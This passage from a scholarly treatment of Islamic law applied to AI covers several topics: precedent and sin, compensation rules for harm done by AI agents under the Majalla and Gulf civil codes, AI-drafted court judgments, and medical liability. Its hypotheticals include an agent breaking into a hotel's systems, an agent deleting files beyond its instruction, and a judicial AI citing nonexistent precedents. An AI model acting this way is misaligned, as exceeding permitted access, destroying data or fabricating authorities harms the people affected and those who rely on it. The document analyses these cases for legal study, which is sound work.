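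The sin of starting a wrong that others follow applies less clearly to an unintended fault. Suppose a chatbot occasionally tells people selling a car that they may hide its defects if the buyer does not ask, which Islamic law forbids. Nobody at the company meant to promote fraud, and the sellers are not copying anything the company did. If its staff sinned, they did so through carelessness. The texts about precedents do not clearly cover carelessness that leads other people to commit a different wrong.

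Carelessness can also set a precedent, though. If one laboratory skips safety tests to release a model before its rivals, and the rivals then skip theirs, all three conditions hold, because the followers are accountable people who copied a wrong. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that competition discourages restraint, and cite Anthropic's retreat from its self-imposed safety limits as an example. They do not discuss precedents in this context, but the hadith gives a reason to treat the first company to relax a necessary safeguard more severely than the fifth.

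Many companies deploy a model that somebody else trained. AbuTaleb and colleagues discuss a similar division of roles on social media, where US law treats platforms like bookshops, which are not responsible for what is in the books, rather than newspapers, which are responsible for what they print. They object that immunity from lawsuits does not make a platform innocent. A car dealer that puts a chatbot on its website is closer to a newspaper, because it chose the chatbot's task and offers the answers to its customers. If the dealer learns that the chatbot gives bad advice and leaves it running, it is knowingly misleading them. The developer is also partly responsible if it knew about the fault and did not warn the dealer.

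Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and alter it. These developers cannot take the weights back, so if the release was wrong, they are in the position of al-Shinqiti's archer. Whether it was wrong depends partly on the rules about helping others to sin, which is different from leading them into it. Al-Marghinani reported that Abu Hanifa saw no harm in selling grape juice to a man who would turn it into wine, because the sin comes only after the juice has changed. Selling weapons during a civil war was different, because the buyer sins with the very thing he bought. Hanbalis forbade selling the juice too. By analogy, a general model that a criminal must first retrain resembles the juice, and one that will write working extortion software for anyone who asks resembles the weapon.

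A user who follows a chatbot's advice to hide a car's defects cannot transfer that sin to the chatbot's developer. In Quran 14:22, Satan tells his followers at the Judgment that he only called them and they answered, so they should blame themselves. In 7:38, people in hell ask God to double the punishment of those who misled them, and he replies that everyone will have double. A user can also become a leader by spreading the advice, for example if a seller posts it in a group for people selling cars and forty of them act on it.

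### A fault that reaches 12,000 people a week

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in "DevDay 2026 Recap". A fault that misled one user in 100,000 would affect 12,000 people a week, or 624,000 in a year if it never misled the same person twice. Not all of them would be followers in the sense of the hadith, because some would ignore the advice and others would act on it in good faith and perhaps not sin.

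The company may not know about such a fault at first. If it tried the model on 10,000 users before release, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that the fault misled none of them. A team that tested this carefully would have done most of what it reasonably could, and according to 2:286, God does not burden a soul beyond its capacity. But 12,000 misled users a week will produce complaints. Once the team has read them, leaving the fault in place is a choice, and the doctrine applies much more strongly.

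The hadith about Cain suggests that the burden could also grow with numbers that nobody foresaw. Cain can hardly have imagined how many murders would follow his, yet he bears a share of all of them. In another hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, a man says a word without thinking about it and falls further into hell than the distance between east and west. In both cases, however, the person had already done wrong. Cain was to blame for killing his brother whether or not he foresaw the later murders. These hadiths support increasing the burden of someone who is already to blame, but they do not make an innocent developer guilty because a product became popular.

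This still seems unfair if two laboratories skip the same test and one has a thousand users while the other has a billion. But the larger one knows roughly how many people it serves, so it took a much greater risk by skipping the test. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that the law requires people to consider the probable consequences of their actions, and can forbid an act that opens the way to a greater harm even when that harm is uncertain. The difference is due to luck only when a small project unexpectedly becomes popular, and even then its makers can respond once they see how many people use it. A defender of the doctrine must either accept that some luck remains or say, as al-Razi does, that God judges the act itself.

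### When nobody follows

A person can follow a chatbot's advice, but when an AI agent acts alone, nobody is following it, and the agent itself cannot sin. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find a cheap room, and it guesses a hotel's password and copies the records of 12,000 guests. No follower has sinned, so there is no follower's burden for the developer's to match. This remains true if the agent learned to do this from another program, because neither program is accountable.

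The developer may still have sinned by releasing an agent that was likely to break into things, but that is a sin of causing harm, and the doctrine about followers adds nothing to it. Jurists would distinguish the direct doer (*mubashir*), whose act itself produced the harm, from the indirect causer (*mutasabbib*), who set up the conditions for it. Compensation would also depend on this distinction.

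The number of people harmed could still add to the developer's burden. Ibn Kathir's commentary on 29:13 includes a report much like the hadith of the bankrupt man, who has to take on his victims' sins once his good deeds run out. In Ibn Kathir's report, Muhammad then recites the verse about "other loads". On this account, those loads can come from victims as well as followers. If the developer wronged the 12,000 guests, each of them has a claim against the developer, whether or not any accountable person broke into the hotel's records.

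### The reward also multiplies

A critic of AI who applies the doctrine to blame must also apply it to credit, since the same hadith promises someone who sets a good example a reward for everyone who follows it. A developer whose program teaches a million people to read may share in the reward for the good they do with that skill. In Qur'an 6:160, four verses before "no bearer of burdens", God counts a good deed ten times and a bad deed once. If the first laboratory to publish its safety failures led its rivals to publish theirs, it would be like the man in the hadith whose gift of a bag of money led others to give.

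Intention limits this reward, because people have only what they intended. A company that helps a million readers purely for money may earn little reward from God. In another hadith, however, Muhammad counts it as charity when a bird eats from a tree that a Muslim planted. AbuTaleb and colleagues also cite the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits, which would favour delaying a release until the makers had corrected a serious fault. But the maxim does not show that building nothing is safer, since a delay can leave people without something they need.

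A large reward does not cancel a wrong to particular people. The bankrupt man had earned his good deeds, but God still gave them to his victims.

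## Who pays when a machine does harm

The hotel guests whose records an AI agent copied may have claims against its developer at the Judgment. But whether anyone owes them money now depends on the rules of compensation (*daman*), which are stricter for someone who does harm directly than for someone who causes it indirectly.

### Direct doers and indirect causers

The Majalla, the Ottoman code of Hanafi law, states the rules most clearly. Its opening articles, most of them maxims, appear in English as *Maxims of Islamic Jurisprudence*, and three of them cover causation:

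- Article 92: a direct doer must make good a loss even if he did not intend it.
- Article 93: an indirect causer does not pay "unless he has acted intentionally".
- Article 90: if a doer and a causer both contribute to a loss, the doer pays.

A man who slips in a shop and lands on a vase is a direct doer, so he pays for the vase. If a man digs a well in a public road and somebody's donkey falls into it, he is an indirect causer.

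The English translation of Article 93 is misleading on its own. The causer is liable only if he did something he had no right to do, which jurists call transgression (*ta'addi*). The digger probably never thought about the donkey, but Article 924 makes him pay because he had no permission to dig there. He would owe nothing if he had dug the well on his own land. Intention can turn a lawful act into a transgression. A hunter whose shot makes a horse bolt and break its leg pays only if he fired to frighten it. If another man drives the donkey into the well, that man pays instead of the digger, because he is the doer.

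These rules still shape modern law. *The Law of Civil Responsibility* (2018), a draft teaching paper from a Stanford Law School programme on Iraq, describes Iraq's compensation rules as much closer to the Majalla than to French law. But the maxims are later summaries. According to *Mecelle-i Ahkâm-ı Adliyye’nin Külli Kâideleri Bağlamında İslam Hukukunda*, a Turkish article on the Majalla's maxims, jurists at first dealt with each kind of harmful act separately, and general principles emerged only from the fourth and fifth Islamic centuries (roughly the tenth and eleventh AD). The particular cases are therefore a better guide to how a machine should be classified.

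### A tool, an animal, a wall and a child

A man who throws a stone through a window has broken the window, and the stone is only his tool. Even a living animal can count as a tool, since the Majalla treats a rider as the direct doer when his horse tramples something. AbuTaleb and colleagues class AI systems as tools too. If that is right, whatever a program does counts as its user's act, and the user pays for all its errors, including those nobody could have foreseen. This rule would favor victims. But the Majalla also excuses a rider whose horse ignores the bit and cannot be held, presumably because he is no longer steering. A person who asks an AI agent to tidy one folder and finds that it has emptied three others could argue that they were not steering either.

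The rule for animals that nobody is steering starts from a hadith that the harm done by a dumb beast is *jubar*, meaning nobody owes compensation for it. The Majalla repeats the rule in Article 94, with exceptions. An owner pays if he watches his animal eat someone's crops and does nothing, or if he lets a bull loose after a neighbour has warned him that it gores. Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ibn Hanbal also made owners pay for crops that their flocks ate at night, because Muhammad reportedly told farmers to guard their fields by day and herders to guard their animals by night. Hanafis generally rejected this distinction.

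Two papers for the Doha session, listed by Ashaari and colleagues as the work of Ahmad al-Haddad of the United Arab Emirates and al-Hasan Jara of Benin, compare AI to a riding animal. According to Ashaari and colleagues, both make the owner or operator pay for harm, as a rider pays for harm done by an animal under his control. *The Liability of Non-Human Acts (Al-‘Ajma’ Jubar)* (2024), a study of the hadith, also finds that jurists liken vehicles to animals in some cases. The comparison works while someone is directing the machine. An agent that runs unattended is more like a loose animal, whose owner usually owes nothing. The rule about flocks at night is more useful here, because it puts the duty of guarding on whoever can be expected to keep watch at that hour. Under that rule, a company that leaves an agent running while its customers sleep has the same duty to guard it as a herder has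 to guard his flock at night.

AbuTaleb and colleagues reject the comparison with a trained dog because designers can explicitly constrain an AI system, for example with guardrails or by requiring a person's approval. They conclude that its unpredictability excuses nobody. Designers do have more control over a program than a breeder has over a dog, but an owner can tie up his dog, which is why the Majalla makes him pay if he ignores a warning that it bites. Constraints make errors rarer but don't rule them out, so some harm will remain after every reasonable precaution.

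Jara's paper also relies on keeping (*yad*, literally "hand"), the liability of a person who has a thing in their possession. In classical law this mostly concerns loss of the thing itself. A thief must replace a stolen lamp even if it breaks through no fault of his, while a trustee pays only for neglect. For harm that a thing does to other people, the nearest case is a wall that falls on a neighbour's house. The wall's owner owes nothing unless an inhabitant of that house warned him and he had time to pull it down. If the wall adjoins a public road, anyone may give the warning. A program open to the public resembles the wall by the road, so the company might be liable for a fault that it leaves in place after any user complains, but it would owe nothing for a fault that no one had noticed.

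A chatbot that takes instructions in words has most in common with a child. Normally the person who carries out an order is responsible, and the person who gave it is responsible only if he used compulsion (Article 89). A child who destroys someone's property pays out of the child's own money, but Hanafi jurists let the child recover the money from an adult who ordered the destruction. The Hanbali Ibn Qudama (d. 1223) went further in cases of killing. If a man orders an insane person, or a child too young to understand, to kill someone, the man faces the penalty for murder, because the killer was only his instrument.

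A machine has no money, so by this analogy the person who gave the order would pay at once. But the analogy covers only what that person ordered. If an adult sends a child to fetch a ledger and the child throws it in the river, the adult did not order that. The hard cases with AI agents arise when an agent does something nobody asked for.

### An agent that deletes a client's records

Suppose Huda, an accountant in Riyadh, tells an AI agent to clear duplicate files from her computer. It deletes seven years of a bakery's invoices, and the bakery then spends 40,000 riyals reconstructing them for the tax office. A software company sold Huda the agent, and a laboratory trained the model it runs on.

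If the agent is a tool, then Huda, the user, destroyed the records herself and owes the full sum, like a man who destroys someone's property believing it is his own. This is hard to dispute if she clicked "confirm" on a list that included the bakery's folder. If the agent went beyond her instruction without asking, she could argue that she was only a causer. A court would then look for a transgression on her part, such as giving the agent access to client files it did not need, or continuing to use it after it deleted the wrong file a month earlier.

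Huda also has a contract with the bakery. Under the Majalla, a paid keeper must replace goods lost through a preventable cause, such as theft, and a backup would have prevented this loss. By analogy, the bakery can probably recover its money from her however a court classifies the agent.

The software company, as deployer, transgressed if it turned off the confirmation step to make its product seem faster. If Huda counts as the doer, Article 90 protects the company from the bakery's claim, but she could try to recover her money from the company under her contract with it. The laboratory transgressed if it knew that the model sometimes deleted files it should have left alone and did not warn the company. If the laboratory gave a clear warning and the company ignored it, the fault is mainly the company's.

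Five of the seven Doha papers on compensation would sort these cases in a similar way. Those by Shawqi Allam of Egypt, Sa'd al-Khathlan of Saudi Arabia and Abkar Madu of Chad, for example, make the manufacturer pay for a defect in the system and the user pay for carelessness. Neither rule covers harm that involves no carelessness and no identifiable defect. Suppose the agent also followed a shared link and deleted records belonging to the bakery's flour supplier, who has never heard of Huda. The laboratory had tested the model well, the company had left every safeguard on, and Huda had used the product as the manual recommends. If all three are only causers, none of them owes the supplier anything, because none has transgressed.

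The agent cannot pay either. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that it is neither a direct nor an indirect causer, since both categories belong to accountable people. That reason is too strong, because a child is not an accountable person and still pays as a direct doer. A machine cannot pay for the simpler reason that it owns nothing and can owe nothing. AbuTaleb and colleagues conclude that liability always returns to the designer, deployer or user, and they think that harms generally arise when companies release immature systems for speed or profit. When that is the cause, somebody has transgressed. In the supplier's case nobody has, and their rules produce a debtor only if Huda counts as the direct doer. (Secular philosophers discuss a similar gap about blame.)

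Another Doha paper, by Muhammad al-Qudah of Jordan, avoids the problem by calling the AI a technical causer and the human the direct doer. This is an odd way to assign the roles, since Huda gave a general instruction and the program took the harmful step. But it would require Huda to compensate the supplier, because a direct doer owes compensation even without fault.

### Three proposed remedies

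Al-Qudah, who is writing mainly about muftis and fatwa institutions, also argues that whoever benefits from the technology and controls it should answer for the harm it does. Several maxims of the Majalla express a similar idea, such as Article 88, which ties a person's burdens to their gains. The best-known, Article 85, had a narrower purpose. In its example, a buyer returns an animal because of a defect, and the seller may not charge him for having used it, because the buyer would have borne the loss if it had died in the meantime. The example concerns who bears the loss of the animal, not harm the animal does to others. Article 94 excuses horse owners when a horse does damage of its own accord, even though they benefit from their horses. The Majalla's drafters also told judges not to decide cases on the maxims alone.

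The principle would not settle who pays the supplier either, because Huda saved an afternoon, the company and the laboratory earned fees, and the bakery may have paid less for its accounts. Al-Qudah's second criterion, control, narrows the choice more.

Muhammad Akram Laldin, the Malaysian jurist who set out three possible legal statuses for AI, proposes layered responsibility, in which the people who create, own, use and program a system would share responsibility for what it does without intention or awareness. Classical law has some precedent for dividing a loss. If a man sits on the hem of a woman's dress and she, unaware of him, tears it by standing up, he owes her half its value. But in that case both people's actions contributed to the tear. Ashaari and colleagues compare Laldin's proposal to strict liability, which makes people pay without proof of fault, and say that it would need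 adapting to fiqh. That would be difficult because Article 93 rules out strict liability for causers, though a legislature could impose it anyway for the public good.

Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India cautiously raises a third possibility, giving AI legal personality so that the system could owe money. A company can pay its debts because it has assets. If Huda's agent had legal personality but no assets, the supplier could win in court and collect nothing, while Huda, the company and the laboratory all said the agent was responsible. A compulsory insurance fund would solve this, much as the *'aqila* once did for accidental killings. But the law could require the company to insure its product without making it a legal person.

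### The codes now in force in Saudi Arabia and the UAE

The supplier may do better under modern Gulf legislation than under the classical rules. Saudi Arabia's civil code took effect in December 2023 and is available in English as the investment ministry's *Civil Transactions Law* (MISA, 2025). Its basic rule, in Article 120, requires compensation for harm caused by fault. Article 132 adds a stricter rule for things that require special care to prevent harm, whether by nature or by law. The custodian of such a thing must pay for the harm it causes unless he proves that the cause was beyond his control, so the supplier would not have to show that anyone had been careless.

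Three points remain open. A court would have to accept that software is a "thing" and that an agent able to delete files needs special care (a spelling checker presumably does not). It would also have to identify the custodian, whom Article 134 defines as the person with actual authority over the thing. The law presumes this is the owner unless custody has passed to someone else. Huda chose the task, the company set the agent's permissions, and the laboratory owns the model and can probably switch it off. The laboratory could therefore be presumed the custodian, although it knows least about Huda's office. Finally, the custodian might argue that the model's behaviour was beyond its control. That defence looks weak, since the law's examples are force majeure and another person's fault, and an error inside the system is neither.

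If several people are liable, Article 127 lets the supplier claim the whole sum from any of them. The court then sets each person's share, dividing the sum equally if it cannot determine the shares. This is close to what Laldin wants. Compensation can include lost profits, but the amount for death and bodily injury still follows sharia rules.

The UAE replaced its 1985 civil code with a new one on 1 June 2026. *New UAE Civil Code* (2026), a summary by the law firm ATB Legal, reports that Article 268 introduces liability for the "guardian of a thing", meaning whoever has actual control of it, and again presumes that this is the owner. But Article 316 of the old code, quoted in Al Tamimi & Company's *The Standard of Care for Special Care Objects and Equipment*, already made people liable for mechanical equipment and for things needing special care. The change for animals is clearer. Their keepers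 used to pay only if they were at fault, and now they pay unless they can prove an external cause, which largely reverses the Majalla's Article 94.

Fiqh still matters in the UAE because courts must turn to sharia when no legislation applies. The old code required judges to prefer the Maliki and Hanbali schools, and the new one requires them to choose the solution that best serves the public interest. A judge who found no statute covering Huda's agent could therefore adopt the rule about flocks at night and make the company pay.

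Contracts can shift some of these costs. Under Article 173 of the Saudi law, the company may exclude its liability to Huda for breach of contract, except for fraud or gross negligence. No agreement can exclude liability for a harmful act. The supplier also never agreed to the company's terms.

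## The Islamic judge and AI in Gulf and sharia courts

If the flour supplier sues, a judge in Riyadh will have to decide who was the custodian of Huda's agent, and software could draft that judgment too. A judge's ruling binds even people who disagree with it, so jurists set stricter qualifications for a *qadi* than for a mufti, and many pious scholars feared the post. Abu Hanifa reportedly went to prison rather than accept it.

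### Who may be a judge

In a handbook on government, al-Mawardi (d. 1058), a Shafi'i judge, listed seven conditions for being a judge. Hanafis relaxed several of them.

| Condition | Al-Mawardi's explanation | Hanafi departure | Would software meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult man | A child is not accountable, and he denied women this kind of authority | Women may judge wherever they may testify, which leaves out the gravest crimes | No |
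| Discernment | A judge needs more than the reason that makes people accountable, because he has to untangle hard cases | None | Disputed |
| Freedom | A slave has no authority over himself, so he can have none over others | None | No, it has an owner |
| Islam | A judge must be someone who could testify against a Muslim | Non-Muslims may judge other non-Muslims | No |
| Probity | A judge must be honest, avoid sin and be trustworthy even when angry | A sinner's appointment is valid, though the ruler should not make it | No, it can neither sin nor avoid sin |
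| Sight and hearing | He must be able to tell the claimant from the defendant | None (Malik allowed a blind judge) | Perhaps, with a camera and microphone |
| Knowledge of the law | He must be qualified for ijtihad | An unqualified man may judge by asking others for fatwas | Perhaps |

Software cannot meet the requirements that a judge be an adult, free, Muslim and upright, however capable it is. It might do well on the knowledge requirement, because a model trained on the manuals of all four schools has covered more law than most human candidates, although it may also make up rules.

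Al-Mawardi's explanation of the requirement that a judge be free is useful, though the requirement itself looks obsolete. He allowed slaves to give fatwas and transmit hadith, because neither gives a person authority over anyone else. By the same reasoning, a jurist could let software relay religious rulings and still refuse to let it decide lawsuits.

Modern states have dropped many of al-Mawardi's conditions for judges. Pakistan and Malaysia have appointed women as sharia judges, and few judges anywhere are qualified for ijtihad. But each of these departures, like the Hanafi ones, still made an accountable person the judge, which is the best answer to a defender of robot judges who asks why the remaining conditions should hold. Hanafis also generally let only those who may testify serve as judges. Since software cannot testify, even the most flexible Sunni school excludes it.

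### What judges answer for

In a hadith in Abu Dawud's collection, Muhammad says that of three kinds of judge, only the one who knows the truth and rules by it will enter paradise. A judge who knows the truth and rules against it goes to hell, and so does one who rules in ignorance.

Muhammad makes no exception for an ignorant judge who happens to be right. So if a judge signs a verdict written by software without knowing why it is correct, the software's accuracy may not excuse him. This comes closer to the missing premise than anything in Quran 6:164, because it makes issuing a decision one has not understood wrong, whatever the result. But the rule applies to judges, and a driver who lets a car choose when to brake is not judging between people.

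Another hadith forbids a judge to rule between two people while he is angry. Jurists extended this to hunger, pain and drowsiness, reasoning that anger is a problem because it keeps a judge from thinking a case through. Software does not get angry, which is an argument in its favour. But the jurists' reasoning also applies to a human judge who has to approve eighty drafts in a morning.

In a third hadith, Muhammad warned litigants that he was only human and that one of them might argue better than the other. If he mistakenly awarded a man something that belonged to his brother, the man should not take it, because it was "a piece of the Fire". So a litigant who knew the property was not his remained accountable even if Muhammad himself ruled for him. If a court's software credits a tenant with rent he never paid and the judge signs the ruling, the tenant still owes the money and sins if he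 keeps it.

Abu Hanifa made an exception for rulings that create or dissolve a contract. If a man brought two false witnesses to swear that a woman had married him, and the judge believed them, Abu Hanifa thought the ruling itself made them husband and wife, although the man had sinned by lying. His two leading students and the other schools disagreed. In Abu Hanifa's view, a verdict can change people's status through the judge's authority alone, so it would matter a great deal if the judge were an AI with no such authority.

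### When a judge is wrong

A judge does not sin by making an honest mistake. Muhammad said that a judge who reasons his way to a ruling earns two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong. The single reward is for his effort, so a judge who signs a draft without reading it is unlikely to earn it.

Someone still has to bear the cost. Al-Kasani, the Hanafi who blamed relatives for not watching a killer more closely, divided it according to whose interest the judge had served:

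- If the judge wrongly awarded property, the winner returns it or pays its value.
- If he wrongly imposed a punishment owed to God, such as amputation for theft, the public treasury pays, because he was acting for the whole community.
- If he was unjust on purpose, he pays from his own money.

Two opinions are attributed to al-Shafi'i on who pays compensation for wrongful deaths. One holds that the treasury pays, and the other that the judge's *'aqila* (clan) does. The second follows a story about Umar. As caliph, he summoned a woman, who was so frightened that she miscarried. Some companions told him he owed nothing because he had only been doing his duty. Ali said he owed compensation, and Umar had his own clan pay it.

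By analogy, the treasury could pay when a judge had good reason to trust a court's software and ruled wrongly because of its error. Most jurists made witnesses pay if they withdrew their testimony after the judge had relied on it. But if software wrongly lists an earlier conviction for a defendant, no witness has testified to it, and the state can recover what it paid only if its contract with the supplier allows it.

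### The debate over robot judges

In *AI Robot Judges and Judicial Decision-Making*, Masoudian, Kazemi and Arabshirazi (2025) describe three arguments for letting machines decide court cases on their own, and also set out the case against. They are Iranian scholars who work mainly within Shi'i jurisprudence.

1. Judging is a collective duty. If enough people perform such a duty, God no longer requires it of the rest, so he seems to care that somebody settles disputes and not who does it.
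2. An act that meets God's requirements should count as valid unless there is evidence against it, whether a human or a machine performs it.
3. God commands only those who are able to obey. A robot that is able to judge could therefore be among those he addresses.

The fact that settling disputes is a collective duty does not show that a machine can fulfil it. Washing the dead is also a collective duty, yet many Hanafis held that people must still wash a drowned man's body, even after it has been under water for hours. They reasoned that God gave the command to human beings, and no human being had done anything. Rain can clean a dirty garment because the garment only needs to be clean, and nobody has a duty to wash it. A supporter of robot judges would have to show that settling disputes is more like cleaning the garment than washing the dead.

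The presumption of validity has a similar weakness. It normally applies when an eligible person has acted and it is unclear whether they did so properly, but whether a robot is eligible is the question in dispute. Jurists also start from the principle that nobody has authority over anyone else without proof, so supporters of robot judges must supply that proof.

Masoudian and colleagues reject the argument from ability mainly on the address view of accountability, under which a robot's ability to carry out a command does not mean the command was addressed to it.

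Opponents of AI judges argue that God's commands are for human beings alone. They add that people were created to perfect themselves by carrying out their duties, and would lose the chance to do so if machines carried out those duties for them. They also regard judging as a trust from God, as in Quran 38:26, where God tells David to judge people with truth. A judge has to weigh testimony, oaths and confessions, and they argue that a robot has no conscious understanding of what it means to swear an oath.

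The self-perfection argument would rule out too much if it applied to every duty, since a farmer who buys a tractor has not given up on perfecting himself. It suits prayer better than judging, which exists mostly for the litigants' sake.

Masoudian and colleagues oppose robot judges, but they reject some opponents' argument that true judgment requires a "complete human", meaning a prophet or an Imam. They reply that today's judges do not meet that standard either. Most judges match the facts of a case to existing law under the supervision of a higher authority, and a robot could conceivably do the same. They conclude that judging is not in itself beyond a machine, and that robot judges are illegitimate for other reasons, notably that they cannot cope with the complexity of a trial. That reason could weaken as the technology improves, but their objection about whom God commands would remain.

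Under one proposal, a judge may use robots as assistants at any stage and admit their data as evidence, but the presiding judge alone must give the final judgment. The proposal also allows robots to take part in ijtihad alongside humans, which goes further than AbuTaleb and colleagues would.

### Courts in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in practice. As of 28 July 2026, its Judicial Department, which runs the emirate's own courts, was preparing what it calls the world's first integrated AI judicial platform. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026) reported that the first phase would begin in September and the rollout would take 18 months. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the platform as a legal assistant that analyses case files, finds precedents, helps judges draft documents and makes recommendations.

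The first phase began operating on schedule, the newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported on 28 September. According to another Emirati paper, Al-Ittihad, it consists of a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts. The Assistant analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, with citations. Its recommendations do not bind the judge, who makes the final decision.

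Abu Dhabi's criminal courts apply a federal penal code to most offences. The code leaves retaliation and blood money to Islamic law, so the classical rules about judges are most directly relevant to cases of killing and injury. Islamic law also shapes the family code for Muslims and fills gaps in civil legislation.

Some of the department's services already run at the fifth degree, where the machine decides alone. The department's undersecretary, quoted in Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026), said that they operate "without human intervention". They cancel travel bans and arrest warrants as soon as someone pays a fine, and release money to creditors. In most of these cases, a judge has already ruled and the system carries out what follows from the ruling. The undersecretary also mentioned requests to prosecutors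 and criminal courts, some of which might call for a decision of their own.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes an older program that already copies the names of the accused and the charges into draft judgments. The department was working on having it draft complete electronic judgments for assault, verbal abuse and criminal damage when the case ends in conciliation or the victim's waiver, and for crimes too old to prosecute. As of March 2026, the UAE had no legislation specifically on AI in criminal proceedings.

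Dubai, which has its own courts, started a digital platform for rent disputes in 2023. Masoudian and colleagues report that AI writes a preliminary judgment there and that a human judge must approve it, which is the fourth degree.

Saudi Arabia applies Islamic law more widely than any other country discussed here, using it in every kind of case alongside a growing number of codes. In 2022 the justice ministry opened a virtual enforcement court that automates much of the collection of debts already established by judgments and similar documents. Automated enforcement raises few questions about who may judge. Codification may matter more in the long run, because a judge who applies a numbered article reasons less for himself than one who works from Hanbali manuals, so software can more easily imitate his work.

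### Courts in Pakistan and Malaysia

Pakistan's trial courts mostly apply codes of British origin, and use Islamic law for marriage, divorce and inheritance among Muslims. The Federal Shariat Court hears appeals in some criminal cases under Islamic law and can strike down legislation that conflicts with Islam. The country's best-known ruling on AI involved neither Islamic law nor the Federal Shariat Court. Jamali (2025), in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, describes a rent dispute between two brothers that began in 2018. The Supreme Court ruled for the landlord in 2025, and Justice Mansoor Ali Shah cited the seven-year delay in recommending AI to the courts.

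Malik (2025), in *SC seeks AI use to enhance efficiency*, quotes the court's condition that AI be "only a facilitative tool". The court also held that algorithms can never override mercy, according to Dawn. It supported using AI to assign cases, so that senior judges could not choose who hears what. Jamali, a civil judge, points out that Pakistan's criminal procedure code already requires the presiding judge to write or dictate each judgment and sign it. That provision dates from 1898, under British rule, so people can demand a human author without relying on any Islamic premise.

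Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested the assistant JudgeGPT with 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts. They randomly assigned judges to receive the assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. The assistant raised the number of cases resolved each year by 6.3 per cent (Pakistan Today, *AI use in trial courts raised disposals by 6pc*, 2026). Opinions by judges who had it contained more AI-written text but were no worse written. Judges trained to use it relied on it more for summaries and editing, and less for open legal questions whose answers are hard to check.

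A well-written judgment can still cite precedents that don't exist. In October 2026 Salahuddin Ahmed, a Karachi barrister, described appealing against a judgment that a trial judge had drafted with AI. He told Geo News (*AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments*, 2026) that he had looked up every precedent it cited and "none of them actually exist". This is one lawyer's account of one case, but he also said that district courts were issuing AI-based decisions and that litigants had to appeal to correct them. Pakistan's judicial policy committee had issued guidelines that April under which AI supports judges and does not replace them. The judge in Ahmed's account had evidently not checked the references, so he ruled in ignorance in the sense of the hadith, even if he happened to reach the right result.

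Malaysia has separate civil and sharia courts. The sharia courts deal with family matters, inheritance and certain religious offences, and only for Muslims. The best-known use of AI is in the civil courts of Sabah and Sarawak, which in 2020 began using a program that suggests sentences in drug and rape cases, though magistrates may depart from them. Because it is used in civil courts, the program, like most of the Pakistani trial, gives little evidence of how well AI would apply Islamic law.

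### What judges could leave to others

Classical judges relied on several kinds of help. Al-Kasani wanted the court's scribe to be upright and learned in the law, and to sit where the judge could see what he wrote. A judge could ask builders about a cracked wall, or midwives about a pregnancy, though jurists disagreed about whether one expert was enough. He also relied on people who made discreet inquiries about witnesses' honesty.

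A judge could appoint a deputy to decide cases only if the ruler had allowed it, and the deputy had to be qualified himself. In his Hanafi manual, al-Marghinani wrote that a ruling by a deputy whom the judge had no power to appoint still stood if the deputy gave it in the judge's presence or the judge approved it afterwards, because in either case the judge had contributed his own opinion, as the law required.

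If a judge found one of his own rulings in the court archive but could not remember the case, Abu Hanifa would not let him act on the document. His two students allowed it, but only because the judge had kept the archive under seal.

### Signing a machine's draft

Suppose an Abu Dhabi judge named Reem is trying a man accused of breaking a shopkeeper's arm. The Judicial Assistant recommends a conviction and drafts six pages.

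If Reem has heard the witnesses and made up her mind before she opens the draft, she has clearly judged. Classical judges normally pronounced their verdicts, and a scribe wrote the record. The software does the scribe's work, and she can read what it has written.

A judge who reads the AI's recommendation first, then goes through the evidence and agrees, has probably still judged the case herself. Al-Marghinani required her to have her own opinion, but he did not require her to form it without help. But people tend to accept a machine's advice, so she may believe she has weighed the evidence when she has only confirmed the recommendation.

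Suppose instead that she reads the draft carefully but not the evidence. According to the draft, two witnesses saw the blow, but one of them told the police that he arrived after it. Reem might notice that the draft cites the wrong article of the penal code, but she cannot notice this error without reading the evidence. Ebussuud could answer a question in half a minute because a mufti rules on the facts as the questioner states them. A judge has to find out what happened, so a practice that was acceptable for fatwas would not be acceptable for verdicts, even if the person signing were equally expert.

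If a judge signs a ruling written by software without reading it, the state will enforce it, but by al-Marghinani's test she has not judged. His rule that a judge could validate a deputy's ruling by approving it later does not help her, because the deputy was qualified, had heard the case, and lacked only permission. When software has written the ruling, nobody qualified has judged the case yet, so her approval would have to supply the judgment as well as the permission.

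A court might try to avoid this by having Reem approve a rule in advance, as the charity's director did when he decided which households came first. Classical law makes that difficult because a verdict settles a particular dispute between particular parties, while a general statement about a type of case is closer to a fatwa or legislation. A judge therefore has to examine each case, which is stricter than anything the law asks of a person giving alms.

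Abu Dhabi's plan for electronic judgments covers two different kinds of case, those that are too old and those in which the complaint has been withdrawn. Ottoman sultans ordered their judges not to hear most claims more than fifteen years old, and jurists accepted that a ruler could limit the courts in this way. Software that rejects a case because it is too old carries out a similar order, and nobody needs to judge unless the parties dispute the dates. But if a woman withdraws a complaint of assault against her husband, someone has to find out whether he pressured her.

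## The physician's liability and AI-assisted treatment

Classical jurists never set conditions of office for doctors as al-Mawardi did for judges. Anyone could offer to treat the sick, and the law regulated doctors mainly by deciding who paid when a patient was harmed.

The basic text on the physician's liability is a hadith, *Sunan Abi Dawud 4586*, in which Muhammad says that anyone who practises medicine without being known as a practitioner "will be held responsible". Abu Dawud noted that only one narrator had transmitted it and said he did not know whether it was sound. Jurists relied on it anyway. Al-Khattabi (d. 998), a commentator on Abu Dawud's collection, knew of no disagreement that a man who harms a patient by going beyond his own knowledge must pay. The practitioner does not face retaliation, because the patient agreed to be treated.

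The man who passed on a similar report, *Sunan Abi Dawud 4587*, said it was about opening veins, making incisions and cauterising. If so, it does not cover someone who only recommends a medicine, and it would not cover the maker of a chatbot either. The Hanbali jurist Ibn al-Qayyim rejected that limit. He thought that an ignorant man must also pay for harm caused by a medicine he prescribed, if the patient took it believing that the man knew his craft.

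### Why a competent physician does not pay

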